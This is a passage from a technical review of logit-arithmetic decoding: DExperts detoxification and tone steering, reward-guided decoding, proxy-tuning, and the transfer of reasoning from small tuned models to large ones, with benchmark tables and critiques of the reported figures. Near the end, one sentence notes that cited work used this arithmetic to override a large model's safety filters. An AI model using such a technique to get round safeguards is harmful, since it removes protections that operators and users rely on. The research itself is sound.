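The two teams found different effects from resampling. With 10 particles, Chan and colleagues got almost the same accuracy without resampling, so most of the benefit came from the weights. Azizi and colleagues lost 3.6 percentage points on MATH-500 when they didn't resample. Their texts were up to 2,048 tokens long, which probably explains the difference, because weights can become more unequal over a long text.

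### Results on real tasks

Chan and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4. For each model, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities under two different prompts for the same task, which is a product with an exponent of one half on each. They used 10 particles and 100 examples per task. Each cell in the table shows the accuracy with the better prompt alone, then the accuracy with the product.

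| Task | Llama | Qwen | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 37.1 → 41.2 | 13.6 → 15.8 | 26.2 → 28.5 |
| Writing database queries | 36.9 → 41.9 | 54.5 → 56.2 | 36.4 → 35.7 |
| Writing JSON to a specification | 86.1 → 88.9 | 95.9 → 95.5 | 87.8 → 87.1 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.6 → 78.1 | 84.8 → 77.2 | 15.4 → 33.1 |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 58.3 → 54.5 | 73.3 → 72.8 | 77.2 → 75.3 |

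The product beat the better prompt in 8 of 15 cases and did much worse than it with Qwen on GSM8K. These results are more mixed than the paper's claim that combining prompts gives consistent gains except on MMLU. The better prompt is a demanding standard, though, since a user wouldn't know in advance which one it was. Multiplying helped most on examples where both prompts were moderately successful, and helped little where one succeeded and the other failed.

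These figures don't isolate the effect of the whole-text correction, because a token-by-token product might have done as well. A direct comparison for Phi on word sorting suggests that the correction helped. The token-by-token product scored 26.2%, no improvement on the better prompt alone, and the whole-text version scored 28.5%, although the confidence intervals overlap slightly. Accuracy for products tended to rise over the first few particles and level off at about 10 particles. On most tasks, runs that approximated the whole-text distribution more closely were also more accurate.

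Multiplying the two probabilities did better than averaging them in 14 of the 15 cases and tied in the other. A model's accuracy is the total probability it gives to correct texts, so the accuracy of an equal-weight average of two models is the average of their accuracies. An average therefore can't be more accurate than the better model, but a product can. If two models each give the right answer a probability of 50% and put the rest on different wrong answers, averaging gives the right answer 50% and multiplying gives it 100%. If they put the rest on the same wrong answer, multiplying also gives 50%.

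The minimum of the two probabilities, another way of demanding agreement, did slightly better still, and beat the better prompt in 9 cases.

The correction is slow. On the JSON task, Llama took 0.33 seconds per example with one prompt, 1.93 seconds with the token-by-token combination, 4.62 seconds with 10 particles and 19.54 seconds with 75. Combining models with different vocabularies took 76 to 155 seconds, because the method then has to work byte by byte.

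None of these tests used an anti-expert. Chan and colleagues note that their usual way of scoring partial texts can fail for some contrastive combinations. For example, a score based on the squared difference between two models' probabilities would be zero for any opening to which both models assign the same probability, so the method would discard that opening even if the probabilities differed sharply later in the text. The ratio in logit arithmetic doesn't have that problem. But dividing by the anti-expert's small probabilities would probably make the weights very uneven, so the method would need many more particles. The tests also left out open-ended writing, which is the setting for most work on tone and toxicity.

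### When whole-text sampling is worse

Correcting for the normalisers helps only if the user wants the whole-text distribution. In *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found a case where the user does not. They studied samplers that, like the plausibility cut-off, keep only the most probable tokens at each step. The normaliser for these samplers is the total probability of the tokens kept.

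The KL divergence between the token-level and whole-text versions can provably grow in proportion to the length of the text. It can't exceed T × log(1/p), where T is the maximum length and p is the smallest share of probability kept at any step. With p = 0.9 and 512 tokens, that limit is 54 nats, which allows very large differences.

They then generated text with Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. In most settings, the whole-text version was less similar to human writing than the token-level version. Token-level text was longer and less repetitive. A plausible reason is that restoring the normalisers favours short, predictable texts. Every normaliser here is at most 1, so a longer text has more factors below 1, and an unpredictable text has smaller ones. A product of two models also has normalisers of at most 1, so it should have the same tendency. That may do no harm for a database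 query with one right answer, but it could matter a great deal for a story.

The right standard for logit arithmetic therefore depends on the claim. The claim that steered text is what a fine-tuned model would have written relies on the KL-regularised derivation, which is about whole replies. But someone who only wants less toxic text can judge the token-level output directly.

### Steering with a reward model

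A related method replaces the logit difference with a reward model, which scores the text so far plus each candidate token:

S(v) ∝ P_ref(v) × exp(r(text so far, v) / β).

The sampler doesn't imitate a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), even though its formula looks just like the one for the best trade-off between reward and KL penalty. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave two reasons for the difference in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*.

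One problem is that developers usually train the reward model on complete replies, which doesn't constrain its scores for incomplete ones. A reward model could give every partial reply a score of zero and still score all complete replies perfectly. Steering with such a model would leave the text unchanged until the last token.

To avoid this, Rashid and colleagues trained a reward model on partial replies too. They then proved that steering with it is still not equivalent to RLHF. For each length i, let Q_i be the optimal distribution over partial replies of i tokens:

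Q_i(partial reply) = P_ref(partial reply) × exp(r(partial reply) / β) / Z_i.

Dividing Q_i for the text so far plus token v by Q_(i−1) for the text so far gives the sampler's formula, up to a factor that doesn't depend on v. So each next-token distribution is proportional to a ratio of two RLHF policies. If the shorter policy were the longer one with its last token left off, this ratio would be an ordinary next-token probability, and the steps would multiply to give a single policy. But each length has its own optimal policy, and in general these policies don't meet that condition.

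The exact correction is to add V/β to each token's logit, where V is the soft value of the context with that token appended. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* proves that sampling token by token with these logits reproduces the whole-text optimum. But computing V requires summing over all possible continuations, whose number grows exponentially with length.

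The output could still be good without this equivalence. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT2-large steered with the partial-reply reward model got an average reward of 2.36, compared with 2.41 for a version trained by reinforcement learning and 1.57 for steering with a reward model trained only on full replies. The method did less well on dialogue with Llama-2-7B, where GPT-4 rated its replies better than those of a model trained with DPO in only 27% of comparisons and rated the two equal in another 14%.

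### When the error is small

The two versions agree exactly if the product of normalisers is the same for every text that matters, even if the normalisers don't equal 1.

This condition holds automatically when the target also serves as the anti-expert and α = 1, because the weights are then the expert's probabilities and every normaliser is 1. Moving away from α = 1 introduces the error. For example, if the reference model gives a curt word 80% and a polite word 20% at some step, and the tuned model gives them 35% and 65%, the normaliser is 0.89 at α = 0.5, about 2.3 at α = 2 and over 70 at α = 5. At a step where the two models agree, it is 1 at any α. A blend of two models therefore stays fairly close to its whole-text counterpart, whereas strong amplification can depart from its counterpart very quickly. This is another reason why decoding-time realignment matched retrained models less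 well at high λ.

The error also tends to be small when the models disagree in only a few places, or when they disagree by similar amounts however the text continues. The error matters more at the start of a text, where one word such as "a" can restrict the sampler to one group of texts, than towards the end, when few continuations remain.

Ignoring the continuations worked well in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026). The method has a model reason through a problem several times, then writes one answer by multiplying the next-token probabilities that follow from each line of reasoning. The exact formula includes a factor for the possible continuations of each candidate token, but the method treats that factor as the same for all tokens, so it cancels. The method still beat power sampling on mathematics and programming problems and ran up to 38 times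 faster. It probably worked because it leaves the reasoning unchanged and multiplies probabilities only for the final answer, where lines of reasoning that reach the same conclusion agree on most of the tokens.

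## Do expert and anti-expert models change tone and toxicity as intended?

DExperts is the best-documented use of logit arithmetic to change toxicity and tone. Liu and colleagues tested it in 2021 on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. Its prompts and measures became a standard benchmark, so later papers show how well the original results have held up.

### Detoxifying GPT-2

The 10,000 prompts were openings with low toxicity scores from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 web sentences, each split into an opening and the rest of the sentence. Even a harmless opening can lead GPT-2 to write something offensive. Each prompt was given 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and α was set to 2.

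The table gives the average toxicity score of each prompt's most toxic continuation, and the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more on Perspective API. Perplexity is computed with the larger GPT-2 XL. Diversity is the number of different three-word sequences, adjusted for length.

| Method | Worst score | Any toxic | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.85 |
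| Expert alone | 0.485 | 46.4% | 40.6 | 0.86 |
| Further training on non-toxic web text (DAPT) | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.2 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 19.1% | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| DExperts, 124M auxiliaries | 0.302 | 11.8% | 38.2 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, 355M auxiliaries | 0.307 | 12.5% | 32.5 | 0.84 |
| DExperts, 774M auxiliaries | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.84 |

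Text generated by the expert alone was nearly as toxic as GPT-2's, so the improvement depends on the contrast between the two auxiliary models. The smallest pair of auxiliary models reduced toxicity slightly more than the largest pair, though with higher perplexity. Generation took twice as long with the smallest pair as with GPT-2 alone, and three and a half times as long with the largest. Training auxiliary models for three minutes on about 650 toxic comments and a matching amount of non-toxic text was enough to bring toxicity down to about GeDi's level.

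The GPT-2 auxiliaries also reduced toxicity in GPT-3 Ada, a model available only through an interface that returned the 100 most probable tokens at each step. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 51.5% to 11.1%.

Human raters saw a smaller difference. They compared single continuations from DExperts and GPT-2, and judged DExperts less toxic only 10% more often than the reverse, while finding the two equally fluent. The difference is probably smaller mainly because the automatic measure takes the worst of 25 continuations. If every prompt were equally risky, GPT-2's 52.0% would correspond to about 3% of individual continuations being toxic, and DExperts' 12.8% to about 0.5%. Most of the pairs the raters saw would then have contained nothing toxic.

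### Why subtraction needs a matching expert

In the version with only an anti-expert, the target also serves as the expert:

steered logits = (1 + α) × target logits − α × anti-expert logits.

Without the expert, toxicity still fell substantially, but perplexity doubled and diversity dropped from 0.85 to 0.73. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a less effective contrast, because the general features of online comments no longer cancel out.

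Suppose a harmless, informal word has a probability of 2% under GPT-2 and 5% under both the expert and the anti-expert, which were trained on comments. With both models, the ratio is 1 and the word's weight doesn't change. Without the expert, the ratio is 2/5, and at α = 2 the word keeps only 16% of its weight. A formal word that comments rarely use, with a probability of 2% under GPT-2 and 0.5% under the anti-expert, gets 16 times its original weight. Steering with only the anti-expert therefore pushes the text away from all comments, not just toxic ones, and towards a narrower set of words that comments seldom contain, which would explain the loss of both fluency and diversity.

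*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) had used a matched contrast for the same reason the year before. It needs only one auxiliary model, fine-tuned on text that begins with a code for its label. At each step the model runs twice on the same text, once with the code for the desired class and once with the opposite code. A model trained on film reviews gives "cinematic" a high probability under either code, so comparing the two cancels the bias toward film vocabulary. Such a model tended to turn any prompt into a film review when it generated text directly, but when it was used to guide GPT-2 XL, the result was book-like text with the intended tone.

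GeDi converts the contrast into a probability that the text belongs to the desired class. Let R(v) be the probability of the text so far plus token v under the desired code, divided by its probability under the opposite code. If the two classes are equally likely beforehand, and leaving out a correction for length, then

S(v) ∝ P(v) × (R(v) / (1 + R(v)))^ω,

where ω sets the strength. When R is far below 1, the fraction is close to R, and the formula reduces to that of DExperts with α = ω. When R is far above 1, the fraction is close to 1 for every token and the steering fades. DExperts has no such limit and applies the ratio in full however clearly the text already belongs to the desired class.

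GeDi's high perplexity in the table may come partly from its recommended settings, which include a penalty for repeating words.

### Changing the tone

To control tone, Liu and colleagues trained each auxiliary model on fewer than 5,000 film reviews and used a weight of 3.2. The table shows how often a classifier judged the continuations positive when the aim was a positive tone. The difficult prompts are those that GPT-2 had always continued negatively.

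| Method | Neutral prompts | Difficult prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 50.0% | 0.0% | 29.3 |
| Positive expert alone | 79.8% | 43.8% | 64.3 |
| GeDi | 86.0% | 26.8% | 58.4 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 60.7% | 4.4% | 46.0 |
| DExperts, 124M auxiliaries | 94.6% | 31.6% | 42.1 |
| DExperts, 774M auxiliaries | 94.5% | 36.4% | 45.8 |

The method almost always produced the intended tone on neutral prompts, whatever the size of the auxiliary models. On difficult prompts it failed nearly two times out of three, though larger auxiliary models helped a little. The expert model alone did better on difficult prompts, but only by steering every text towards films. Subtracting a negative model without adding a positive one barely worked, since a text that isn't negative can still be neutral.

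Negative steering, with α = −3.2, cut positive continuations to 3.8% on neutral prompts and from 99% to 36% on prompts that GPT-2 had almost always continued positively. For example, given "Trust in automation can only evolve from", the model continued with "awareness and acceptance of the importance of automation to business success" under positive steering and "bad thinking: automation will fail because its logic is incoherent" under negative steering.

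The classifier's scores are weak evidence because it was trained on the same dataset of film reviews as the auxiliary models. High scores could reflect the vocabulary of reviews as well as a real change of tone. Human ratings reduce this concern. For negative continuations of positive prompts, raters preferred DExperts to GPT-2 and three other methods in 62–78% of comparisons. GeDi came close to DExperts on tone, but its text was much less fluent and relevant.

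### What re-scoring did to the results

Perspective API has changed since 2021. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts openings and found that the number classed as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. The score for the opening "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 in the original dataset to 0.11.

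Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, therefore re-scored the older methods before comparing them with their own.

| Method | Worst score, 2021 | Worst score, 2023 | Any toxic, 2021 | Any toxic, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 0.384 | 52.0% | 25.7% |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.270 | 36.0% | 9.3% |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.242 | 21.7% | 5.5% |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.201 | 12.8% | 2.1% |

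The order stayed the same, which supports the original conclusion, but the size of the effect changed. By the last measure, DExperts made toxic continuations about four times rarer in 2021 and about twelve times rarer in 2023. The change in the scorer alone could explain this difference.

Deng and Raffel's method steers with a reward model instead of a logit difference. At one moderate setting it beat DExperts on toxicity, with a worst score of 0.183 and toxic continuations for 1.4% of prompts. Its reported perplexity was also much lower, at 13.1 compared with 32.4, but this gap is not a reliable measure of their relative fluency. The table lists unsteered GPT-2 at 11.3, less than half the 2021 figure, but keeps the 2021 figure for DExperts.

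*TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) later made DExperts look much worse than it was. Token-by-token steering ignores what may follow, so the paper's method, TRACE, uses a hidden Markov model, a simple statistical model of sequences, trained to imitate the target model. TRACE uses it to calculate how likely the text is to end up non-toxic after each candidate token, which adds only about 10% to generation time. The paper's table gives a worst score of 0.187 for TRACE and 0.314 for DExperts. But the DExperts figure is the 2021 one, while the GPT-2 figure beside it, 0.385, matches the later scorer.

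In Deng and Raffel's re-scored figures, by contrast, DExperts and the basic version of TRACE were almost level on toxicity. DExperts had a slightly higher worst score, 0.201, but a slightly smaller share of prompts with a toxic continuation, 2.1% compared with 2.6%. A stricter version of TRACE did better on both measures, with 0.163 and 1.6%. TRACE had a clearer advantage in fluency, where the basic version raised perplexity by about 8% over its own GPT-2 baseline, compared with 27% for DExperts.

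Human ratings don't depend on a scorer that changes. *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2022) introduced UDDIA, which adjusts a few of the target model's parameters during generation. Human raters scored toxicity from 1 to 5, giving GPT-2 an average of 1.66, DExperts 1.25 and UDDIA 1.20. For fluency, where higher is better, GPT-2 averaged 3.86, DExperts 3.71 and UDDIA 3.77. Like Liu and colleagues' raters, this second group found DExperts less toxic than GPT-2, but they also noticed a small loss of fluency that the first group hadn't.

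### Problems with the measures

Perspective API was trained on online comments, and *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) argues that its scores are unlikely to mean much for generated text that differs substantially in length, topic or style. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) adds that a score doesn't correspond to severity or to the share of people who would object. The cut-off of 0.5 is therefore a convention, and counting the texts above it can make a small shift in scores look like a large change in behaviour.

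Using the same scorer for training and evaluation also risks circularity. Hartmann and colleagues list DExperts among the methods trained on Perspective labels, but Liu and colleagues trained it on labels from human annotators. The criticism applies more directly to TRACE, whose toxicity classifier was trained on Perspective scores. Still, DExperts isn't wholly independent of Perspective, because its training comments came from a competition run by Jigsaw, the company that develops Perspective. The auxiliary models and the scorer may therefore reflect similar definitions of toxicity.

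Nobody will be able to repeat these measurements after 31 December 2026, when Perspective API will shut down, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have released scores for 5.9 million existing texts, but these don't cover the output of a new model.

Perplexity can mislead too, because repetitive text tends to score well on it. Weng and colleagues trained GPT-2 with DPO to avoid toxicity and got a perplexity of 21.6, better than the original model's 25.6. But diversity fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and the entropy of the continuations, a measure of how varied they are, fell from 52.1 to 39.5. With DExperts using both auxiliaries, by contrast, perplexity rose and diversity hardly changed.

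### How the evidence fares on the five tests

DExperts changes tone and toxicity as intended. Two groups of human raters agree with the classifiers on the direction of the change, but the size of the change depends heavily on the measure.

It also responds predictably to the weight, α, at least within the range that Liu and colleagues tried. They varied α from 1.0 to 2.2 for toxicity and from −3.4 to 3.4 for tone, and found a smooth trade-off between the strength of the effect and perplexity. Near the ends of the range for tone, further losses of fluency came with smaller changes in tone. These results are averages over 1,000 prompts, so they don't predict how any one text will respond. They also don't cover the collapse that can occur at much higher weights.

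The evidence on coherence is good, but it comes from outputs of only twenty tokens. That is about one sentence, too short to reveal problems that build up over a long answer.

The evidence is weakest on whether steering leaves other behaviour unchanged. In a small rewriting trial, Liu and colleagues replaced the target model with one that reproduces its input, and steered it with the auxiliary models for tone. The tone changed as intended, but the facts changed too. A complaint about a restaurant with great food but rude staff became "A very nice restaurant", and a sentence calling oat milk good for the environment was rewritten to say it was bad.

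Yang and colleagues report that DExperts amplifies social bias, though their figures are mixed. On pairs of prompts that differed only in gender, DExperts widened the gap in perplexity from 5.5 to 6.3 but slightly narrowed the gap in toxicity. These benchmarks don't measure harm to minority dialects.

DExperts passes part of the last test, which covers new inputs and other controls. Its tone control, learned from film reviews, also worked on ordinary web prompts, and its auxiliary models, built from GPT-2, worked on GPT-3. But Liu and colleagues didn't try combining several controls.

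## Can a small pair of models pass its post-training on to a larger one?

The auxiliary models in DExperts differed in one narrow trait. Post-training changes much more. It turns a model that merely continues text into one that answers questions, refuses some requests and works through problems step by step. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, tried to carry all of this from a small model to a large one. Their method, proxy-tuning, is emulated fine-tuning applied one token at a time, with α = 1. It adds the logit difference between a small tuned model and its untuned version to the logits of a large untuned model. The same sum can be grouped differently:

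steered logits = small tuned + (large untuned − small untuned).

In this form, the method starts from a small model that behaves well and adds the effect of larger-scale pre-training. Anyone who can run proxy-tuning already has the small tuned model, which takes much less compute to run by itself. To be useful, the combination therefore has to outperform both that model and the large untuned one.

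### The Llama 2 experiments

Meta released Llama 2 in 2023 in untuned and Chat versions at three sizes. The team used the pair with 7 billion parameters to steer the untuned 13B and 70B models. They tested the steered models on AlpacaFarm's open-ended instructions, where GPT-4 compared their answers with an older model's, and on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. They also used ToxiGen, which prompts a model with a list of hateful statements, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 often misleading questions. The last column shows how far steering moved the 70B model from its untuned score towards 70B Chat's score.

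| Benchmark | 7B Chat | 70B untuned | 70B steered | 70B Chat | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, win rate | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |
| ToxiGen, toxic replies | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% |
| TruthfulQA, written answers | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% |

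Liu, Han and colleagues report that steering closed, on average, 88% of the gap between the untuned and Chat models at 70B and 91% at 13B. These averages make steering look more effective than it is, because much of the gap came from the untuned models often failing to address the question when their prompts had no worked examples. 7B Chat already answers questions, so its scores are a better starting point. Measured from there, the steered 70B model covered 70% of the distance to 70B Chat on AlpacaFarm, 31% on GSM8K and 27% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA.

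On programming problems, steering a larger model sometimes worked no better than using the small expert alone. The 7B expert, a version of Llama 2 trained on Python code, solved 68.9% of the problems in one benchmark within ten attempts. The steered 13B model solved 65.7%, and the steered 70B model solved 70.7%. On a second benchmark, the expert alone beat both steered models. Direct training took the 70B model to 89.2% on the first benchmark, so larger models do learn more from code, but the small pair didn't pass on that extra learning.

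Proxy-tuning did better with a small model fine-tuned on a single task. On trivia questions, the steered 70B model scored 62.7%, against 63.1% for a 70B model trained on the same task. But a 70B model trained with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable parameters, scored 75.3%, so the 63.1% model was a weak baseline. The share of the gap that proxy-tuning closes depends heavily on how well the large model used for comparison was trained.

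### Few tokens change

Proxy-tuning changed the most probable next token at 13.5% of positions on GSM8K and 24.6% on ToxiGen, with the other tests in between. Most of the changes came near the start of an answer. On TruthfulQA, the words whose probability rose most came from phrases such as "There is no scientific", "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide". In GSM8K equations, the probability of the chosen token rose by 0.131 on average to the left of the equals sign, where the model sets up the calculation, and by 0.056 to the right, where it states the result.

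Later work found even sparser changes. *Logit Grafting* reports that adding a small pair's logit difference changed only 4–13% of generated tokens, mostly where the target model was uncertain. In *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied a 32B model trained in mathematical reasoning through reinforcement learning. They fed 50 of its solutions, token by token, to the same model before that training. The earlier model's first choice matched 95.2% of the tokens, and the mismatches were often words that begin a check or a new approach.

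Even if post-training makes only rare changes, it can do more than adjust style, which a small model can learn as well as a large one. A single word such as "check" can lead a model to find a mistake and reach a different answer.

The few tokens that steering changes are also not necessarily the right ones. When Ouyang and colleagues repeated the test with a steered model, the match with the trained model rose from 95.2% to 96.4%, so about three quarters of the mismatches remained. Yet steering with the larger pairs recovered most of the improvement in accuracy. The steered model solves many of the same problems as the trained one without closely matching how it writes.

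### Where the facts come from

If style and knowledge separate cleanly, enlarging the untuned model should make answers more factual, and enlarging the tuned pair should make them more helpful. Mitchell and colleagues tested this with emulated fine-tuning on three families of models, using models as large as Falcon-180B. They used 256 everyday requests and 256 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and GPT-4 scored the answers for factual errors and helpfulness.

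In their main case, which they call up-scaling, a small pair steers a large untuned model. This closed nearly 70% of the gap in factuality between a small tuned model and a large tuned one, but less of the gap in helpfulness. Steering a small untuned model with a large pair did more for helpfulness. To some extent, then, factuality depends more on the size of the untuned model, and helpfulness more on the size of the pair. However, GPT-4 judged factuality, and it agreed with human fact-checkers only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained an error. The researchers examined 30 of the disagreements themselves and sided with GPT-4 in 77%.

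The TruthfulQA results are harder to interpret. In written answers, the steered Llama 2 70B model was truthful 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for 70B Chat. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that steering preserves knowledge that direct training damages. But on multiple-choice questions, 70B Chat scored nine points higher. If steering had preserved more knowledge, it should have helped there too. A simpler explanation is that steering makes the model more likely to call something a myth, which would help on a test made of misleading questions.

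A small pair can also pass on facts. The proxy-tuning paper trained a 7B model on news articles retrieved for a set of multiple-choice questions about recent events, which raised the model's accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%. Adding its logit difference to GPT-3.5, whose training data reportedly ended in 2021, raised that model's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. The gain is small but statistically significant, and a change of style could not have produced it. The logit difference contains whatever fine-tuning changed in the small model, so some of the news it learned can transfer too.

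### Passing on the ability to reason

Mathematics is a harder test, because a model has to choose a method and carry it through. According to *Logit Grafting*, a 1.5B pair closed 84–92% of the gap in mathematical accuracy between an untuned 7B model and its fully post-trained version. The pair also raised the GSM8K accuracy of LLaMA-3-8B, a model from another family, by 15%, after the researchers mapped one vocabulary onto the other. The steered 7B model beat the small post-trained model "in several settings", which implies that it didn't do so in all of them.

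Ouyang and colleagues got much lower figures for models of the same sizes. They took logit differences from small Qwen2.5 models trained by reinforcement learning and added them to the logits of larger models without that training. The table shows the share of the gap that steering recovered, averaged over six sets of mathematics problems.

| Pair | 7B target | 14B target | 32B target |
|---|---|---|---|
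| 1.5B | 45% | 37% | 27% |
| 7B | – | 84% | 63% |
| 14B | – | – | 85% |

These averages are calculated from the accuracies in the paper. The paper lists the 1.5B pair's recovery rate on the 32B target as 84%, but its accuracies give 33%. The 1.5B row probably understates what such a pair can do, because the prompt in these tests differed from the one used to train the small model. The two papers may also have studied different kinds of post-training. But the pattern holds without the 1.5B row. The 7B pair recovered less on the 32B target than on the 14B one, and the 14B pair did better on the 32B target than the 7B pair did. Wu and colleagues' 110-million-parameter pair, which made a 70B model worse, also fits the pattern.

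The shortfall was largest on the hardest problems. With the 14B pair, the 32B model scored 95.3% on GSM8K, compared with 95.7% for the directly trained model. On the competition problems of AIME 2024, it scored 18.3%, while the directly trained model scored 27.6%. It still beat the trained 14B model on all six test sets, so the large model was itself contributing to the results.

In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025), Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues attempted a larger change with a method called ThinkLogit. They wanted a model that normally gives short solutions to reason at length, checking its work and going back when it finds a mistake. Their expert was a 1.5B model trained on 800,000 examples of long reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, and their target was Qwen2.5-32B. On five sets of mathematics and science questions, the target alone averaged 32.3%, the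 expert alone averaged 32.5%, and the two together averaged 40.2%.

That is better than either model could do alone, but a 32B model trained directly on long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 57.2%, so steering closed about a third of the gap. Zhang and colleagues say an improved version of their method closes 77% of the gap to another fine-tuned model, s1.1-32B. They calculated this from an average of 44.5% for s1.1-32B, but the five scores they list for it average 50.5%, which reduces the share to 52%.

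Steering also worked best when the target generated the first 100 tokens alone. Starting at the first token made the text repetitive and gave the lowest accuracy, while waiting much beyond 200 tokens let the target settle into its usual short solutions. In the Llama 2 experiments, by contrast, steering changed the earliest tokens the most. The best point to steer seems to depend on what the small pair has learned.

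Merely making the target write more did not work as well. Replacing the end of an answer with "Wait" and putting an example of long reasoning in the prompt both produced longer answers, but accuracy was generally lower than with ThinkLogit and sometimes lower than without any intervention.

### Does the large model inherit the small one's mistakes?

Mistakes that tuning left unchanged in the small model cancel in the subtraction, but those it introduced or reinforced carry over to the combination. Suppose the next digit in a calculation should be 7, and the large model gives 7 a probability of 80% and 9 a probability of 20%. The small model initially gives each digit 50%, and tuning moves it to 20% for 7 and 80% for 9. Tuning has therefore multiplied the two probabilities by 0.4 and 1.6. Applying the same ratios to the large model and normalizing lowers its probability for the right digit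 from 80% to 50%.

The pair also can't pass on what the small model didn't learn from tuning, which probably explains much of the shortfall in programming and competition mathematics.

In *Proxy OPD*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the changes from training a small model resemble those from training a large one. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B on mathematics by reinforcement learning. On 2,048 texts written by the 8B model before this training, they compared how much the training had changed each token's log-probability in the two models. Within a text, the changes had an average correlation of 0.63. The rank correlation was only 0.32, which suggests that the two models agreed better on a few large changes than on the many small ones.

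The correlation would be 1 if the logit difference matched the 8B model's own change exactly or was off by a constant factor. But the 8B model's change is an imperfect standard, because reinforcement learning is noisy and even two training runs of the same 8B model might not correlate perfectly.

The team used the small pair's difference to train the larger model rather than adding it during generation. For a single context, this training ideally gives the same result as logit arithmetic, so it gives some idea of the best weight, α. Results peaked at the equivalent of α = 0.93 for a 4B pair and 0.64 for the 1.7B pair. The lower weight for the smaller pair makes sense if its difference contains more error, since lowering the weight also reduces the error.

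The gain from using the larger model varied by task. With the 1.7B pair, the 8B model averaged 36.6% on competition mathematics, compared with 25.5% for the small trained model. On instruction-following, it scored 45.1%, compared with the small model's 46.3%. With the 4B pair, it scored 47.5% on mathematics, only one point above the small model but three points above an 8B model that the team trained directly for 400 steps. With an older Qwen2.5 pair, it scored 52.5%. A small pair can therefore do at least as well as direct training, especially if its own training was longer or better.

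Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent inherited mistakes by training their expert further on two kinds of comparison. In the first, it learned to prefer the target's correct solutions to its own incorrect ones, and in the second, to prefer its own correct solutions where the target had failed. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, this raised the combination's accuracy from 62.2% to 63.7%. Training the expert only to correct the target, using the second kind alone, lowered accuracy to 57.2%. Consistent proxy tuning goes further by including the large model in the expert's training, but, as *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) points out, this requires frequent queries to the large model.

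The arithmetic also transfers unwanted behaviour as readily as wanted behaviour. Zhang and colleagues cite work that used it to override a large model's safety filters.

### Training a reusable reward

Proxy-tuning computes its adjustment by subtracting one model's logits from another's. In *Portable Reward Tuning*, Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) train a single model to produce the adjustment directly. It outputs a reward for each possible next token, and the method adds this to the token's log-probability under the untuned model. As in ordinary fine-tuning, training raises the probability of the correct next token in a set of example answers. Here that probability comes from the two models together, and training updates only the reward model. Afterwards, the user can replace the untuned model with a larger or newer one that has the same vocabulary.

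The researchers trained rewards on a large set of instructions and answers, then moved them between models in the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families. On GSM8K and on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, the method's accuracy was comparable to emulated fine-tuning's, and it required running one auxiliary model instead of two. In one example, the untuned Llama-3-8B answered a problem with 18, but with a reward trained with a 1B model, it worked through the problem in steps and reached the correct answer, 21.

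They also proved a limit on how much the combination changes when the untuned model is replaced. If the KL divergence between the old and new untuned models is at most ε, and the reward is not too extreme, the divergence between the two combinations is at most of the order of √ε. This guarantees little for a major upgrade, because people replace a model to get different predictions. A reward can also contain corrections that only the old model needed. If the old model gave a correct answer too little probability, the reward raises that answer's probability in the new model too, even if it was already right.

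### Long tasks and the largest models

In the tests described here, models answered a question, wrote a short program or gave about a page of advice. Ouyang and colleagues' mathematics experiments were the longest, allowing up to 16,384 tokens. Their programming tests, in which a 7B pair improved a 14B model on all three benchmarks, used self-contained problems. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test coding, planning or tool use.

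An agent that works for hours reads files, runs commands and reacts to the results. Each action changes what it reads next, so an early mistake can affect everything after it. It also spends much of its time in contexts that may look nothing like the small pair's training data. The repetition that Zhang and colleagues saw when they steered from the first token suggests that good behaviour on short answers may not last.

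There is even less evidence on the largest models. The largest target in these experiments was Falcon-180B, which dates from 2023. The GPT-3.5 test was limited to choosing one of four letters, because OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only five tokens and could not continue a partly written reply.

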